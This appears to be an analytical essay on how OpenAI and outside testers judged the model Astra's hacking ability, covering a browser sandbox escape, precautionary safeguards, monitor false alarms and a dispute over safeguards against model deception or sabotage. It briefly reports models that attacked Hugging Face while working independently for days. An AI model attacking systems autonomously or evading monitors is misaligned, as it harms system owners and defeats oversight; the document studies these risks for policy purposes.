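Astra clearly improved on Sol. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the benchmark, which matters because real systems change, and a zero-day may be in a public database by the time the next model is tested. The difficulty labels are less reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. There were only seven Elite challenges, so even if Astra had a 35% chance of solving each, it would fail all seven about one time in twenty.

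OpenAI's experts tested Astra under very different conditions.

| | OpenAI's expert-led assessments | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A hardened browser and a hardened operating system | 226 challenges on many kinds of software and devices |
| Access | Source code, research tools, the web and up to 64 subagents | Set separately for each challenge, with no public internet |
| Time | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | A fixed limit on time or tokens, not published |
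| Result | A working exploit for each | 86 challenges solved, but no fully hardened target broken |

In a browser challenge that Irregular describes, Astra found a flaw and ran its own code inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such code. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra had to escape the sandbox as well, and it did so on the official release.

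Access to source code probably mattered too. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of both targets, but in one of the phone challenges that Irregular describes, Astra had to work out how the system's components functioned without it. An attacker can get the source code of open-source software, so OpenAI's conditions were realistic for many targets, but not for products whose code is secret.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI showed that Astra could break each of two hardened targets at least once when it had plenty of time and information. Irregular found that Astra did not break a fully hardened target within the limits of its benchmark. The findings would conflict if Irregular had tested the same browser, with the same protections and resources, and Astra had repeatedly failed. Neither company has published a definition of "hardened" or "fully hardened" that would let outsiders compare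 the targets properly.

Irregular's results do weaken OpenAI's case that Astra can break "many" hardened systems, because Irregular searched much more widely but added no fully hardened target to the two hardened ones OpenAI reports. OpenAI mentions "several" long evaluations on real targets but gives results only for the browser and the operating system, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra failed on others.

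For an ordinary organisation, this disagreement matters less than Irregular's finding of meaningful risk. Attackers can choose poorly protected targets, and Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost much less than Sol's, although the two models have the same price per token. Both findings support strong safeguards before release. The Critical label matters most inside OpenAI, because it also requires safeguards during development.

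### The case for acting before the answer is clear

Hacking ability grows a lot in the time it takes to build and run good tests. After three months, the time horizon is about 1.6 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months, and about 1.3 times as long if it doubles every 8 months. Suppose a developer's best model has 70% of the time horizon at which it would be dangerous. Three months later, the developer's newest model would be past the dangerous level at the faster rate but still short of it at the slower one.

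While testers examine a model, its developer may continue training, so the verdict may describe a version that has already been replaced. This matters more the longer the evaluation takes. OpenAI needed 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm verdict on Astra, and even at the faster rate the time horizon would grow by only about 13% in that time. Building a new test takes much longer. Irregular started building FrontierCyber six months before introducing it.

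Releasing a model is also harder to undo than taking precautions. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall the exploits that customers have already built. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the model either. A precautionary designation is easier to withdraw, and Google withdrew one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. But defenders can't recover the time they spent without full access.

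The costs of the two possible errors are also unequal. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is past the threshold, $L$ the expected loss if it is and the developer adds no safeguards, $r$ the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and $C$ their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If an unprotected model past the threshold has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss $L$ is $2 billion. Safeguards that cost $100 million and prevent half that loss are worth having whenever $p$, the probability that the model is past the threshold, is above 10%. "We cannot rule it out" could then be a good enough reason to act, provided the chance is not tiny.

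The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same safeguards break even only when the developer is certain that the model is past the threshold. Nobody knows the true figure. The modest harm recorded so far is a reason to doubt high estimates for models that attackers already have, but it is much weaker evidence about a model with new abilities.

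Less burdensome safeguards therefore need less evidence, and OpenAI's decisions roughly fit this pattern. In February 2026 OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming but did not immediately open full API access, which would have let them run the model automatically at scale (Fortune, 2026). In August, when it had stronger evidence about Astra, OpenAI took the more burdensome step of pausing internal work that did not meet its new security rules.

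### The burden on defenders

Safeguards against attackers also hinder security professionals, who need to attack systems to test them. In OpenAI's tests of defenders' tasks, the ordinary version of Astra completed only 2.4% of those that involved building an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and 7.4% of those that involved simulating an attack. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, the figures rose to 92% and 76.9%.

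Monitors make mistakes too. On deliberately difficult examples, only about 24% of the GPT-5.3-Codex answers that OpenAI's monitor flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as many dangerous answers as possible, accepting more false alarms. The share would probably be different in everyday use, and OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it expected to send only a very small portion of traffic to a weaker model. False alarms may also make reviewers slower to find real attackers.

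Before it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

Supporters of precaution can reply that access programmes restore most of the lost ability to the people who need it. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every test task that involved finding, analysing and fixing flaws. This helps organisations that OpenAI has approved but does little for a small company still waiting for approval, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Faster and cheaper vetting would reduce this burden without opening the model to everyone.

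### Alarm that helps sales

A developer that warns a model is dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and in the next sentence says it is the company's first Critical model. A customer who wants the best model could easily read the second statement as support for the first.

A claim can help sales and still be true, and Astra's case has a good deal of support from outside the company. Irregular and AISI both found large improvements over Sol, though Irregular's results don't fully match the Critical definition. OpenAI also accepted delays and restrictions that cost it money, which it would have had little reason to do just for publicity.

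The suspicion is more reasonable when a designation is precautionary, because the developer gets the attention without having to prove anything. The outside evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed, since Irregular found that the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench. OpenAI published that result along with its own, so readers could see how uncertain the verdict was. A developer that said it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but didn't publish its evidence, would deserve much less trust.

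### Discretion and the Midas Project's complaint

Critics can also object that a designation does little if the developer then decides for itself that its safeguards are good enough. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. The framework allowed this, since it lets a company release a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and approved the safeguards.

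GPT-5.3-Codex had already led to a dispute about this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53 by releasing the model. The law, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. Penalties could reach millions of dollars.

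The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High hacking ability without putting in place safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage. OpenAI's framework required those safeguards before large-scale internal use of any model with High hacking ability.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

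The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

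The critics have the better argument about consistency. OpenAI treated the model's hacking ability as High because it could not rule that level out, but assumed the model had no long-range autonomy because it had not found any. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and described the model's range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". If it had been equally cautious about both abilities, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

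Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. Johnston returned to the complaint in July, arguing that the models that attacked Hugging Face had operated independently for days and so clearly had long-range autonomy. Their behavior makes the question of safeguards for those models more pressing, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. The break-in itself fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

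One argument for precautionary designation is that a public designation gives outsiders specific promises to check. The Midas Project could bring this complaint only because OpenAI had a threshold and had treated the model as past it. But this scrutiny gives developers a reason to avoid designations, since a company with no threshold for hacking can't be accused of ignoring one. Laws that required every large developer to have such a threshold would weaken that incentive.

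### When a developer can never rule anything out

If every test score is a lower bound, a developer could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model and any threshold. The phrase would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and customers and staff might start to ignore it.

Developers have not used it that freely so far. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking but, in the same document, ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement. In July 2026 it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical, and a month later it did not extend the Astra warning to Sol.

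A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger is most useful when the developer has said beforehand which results would rule it out. OpenAI came close to doing this for Astra in biology, when it published a provisional threshold of 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40. If developers published a similar threshold for each hacking test, along with the scaffold, the token budget and the date of the next test, outsiders could see when a precaution should begin and end.
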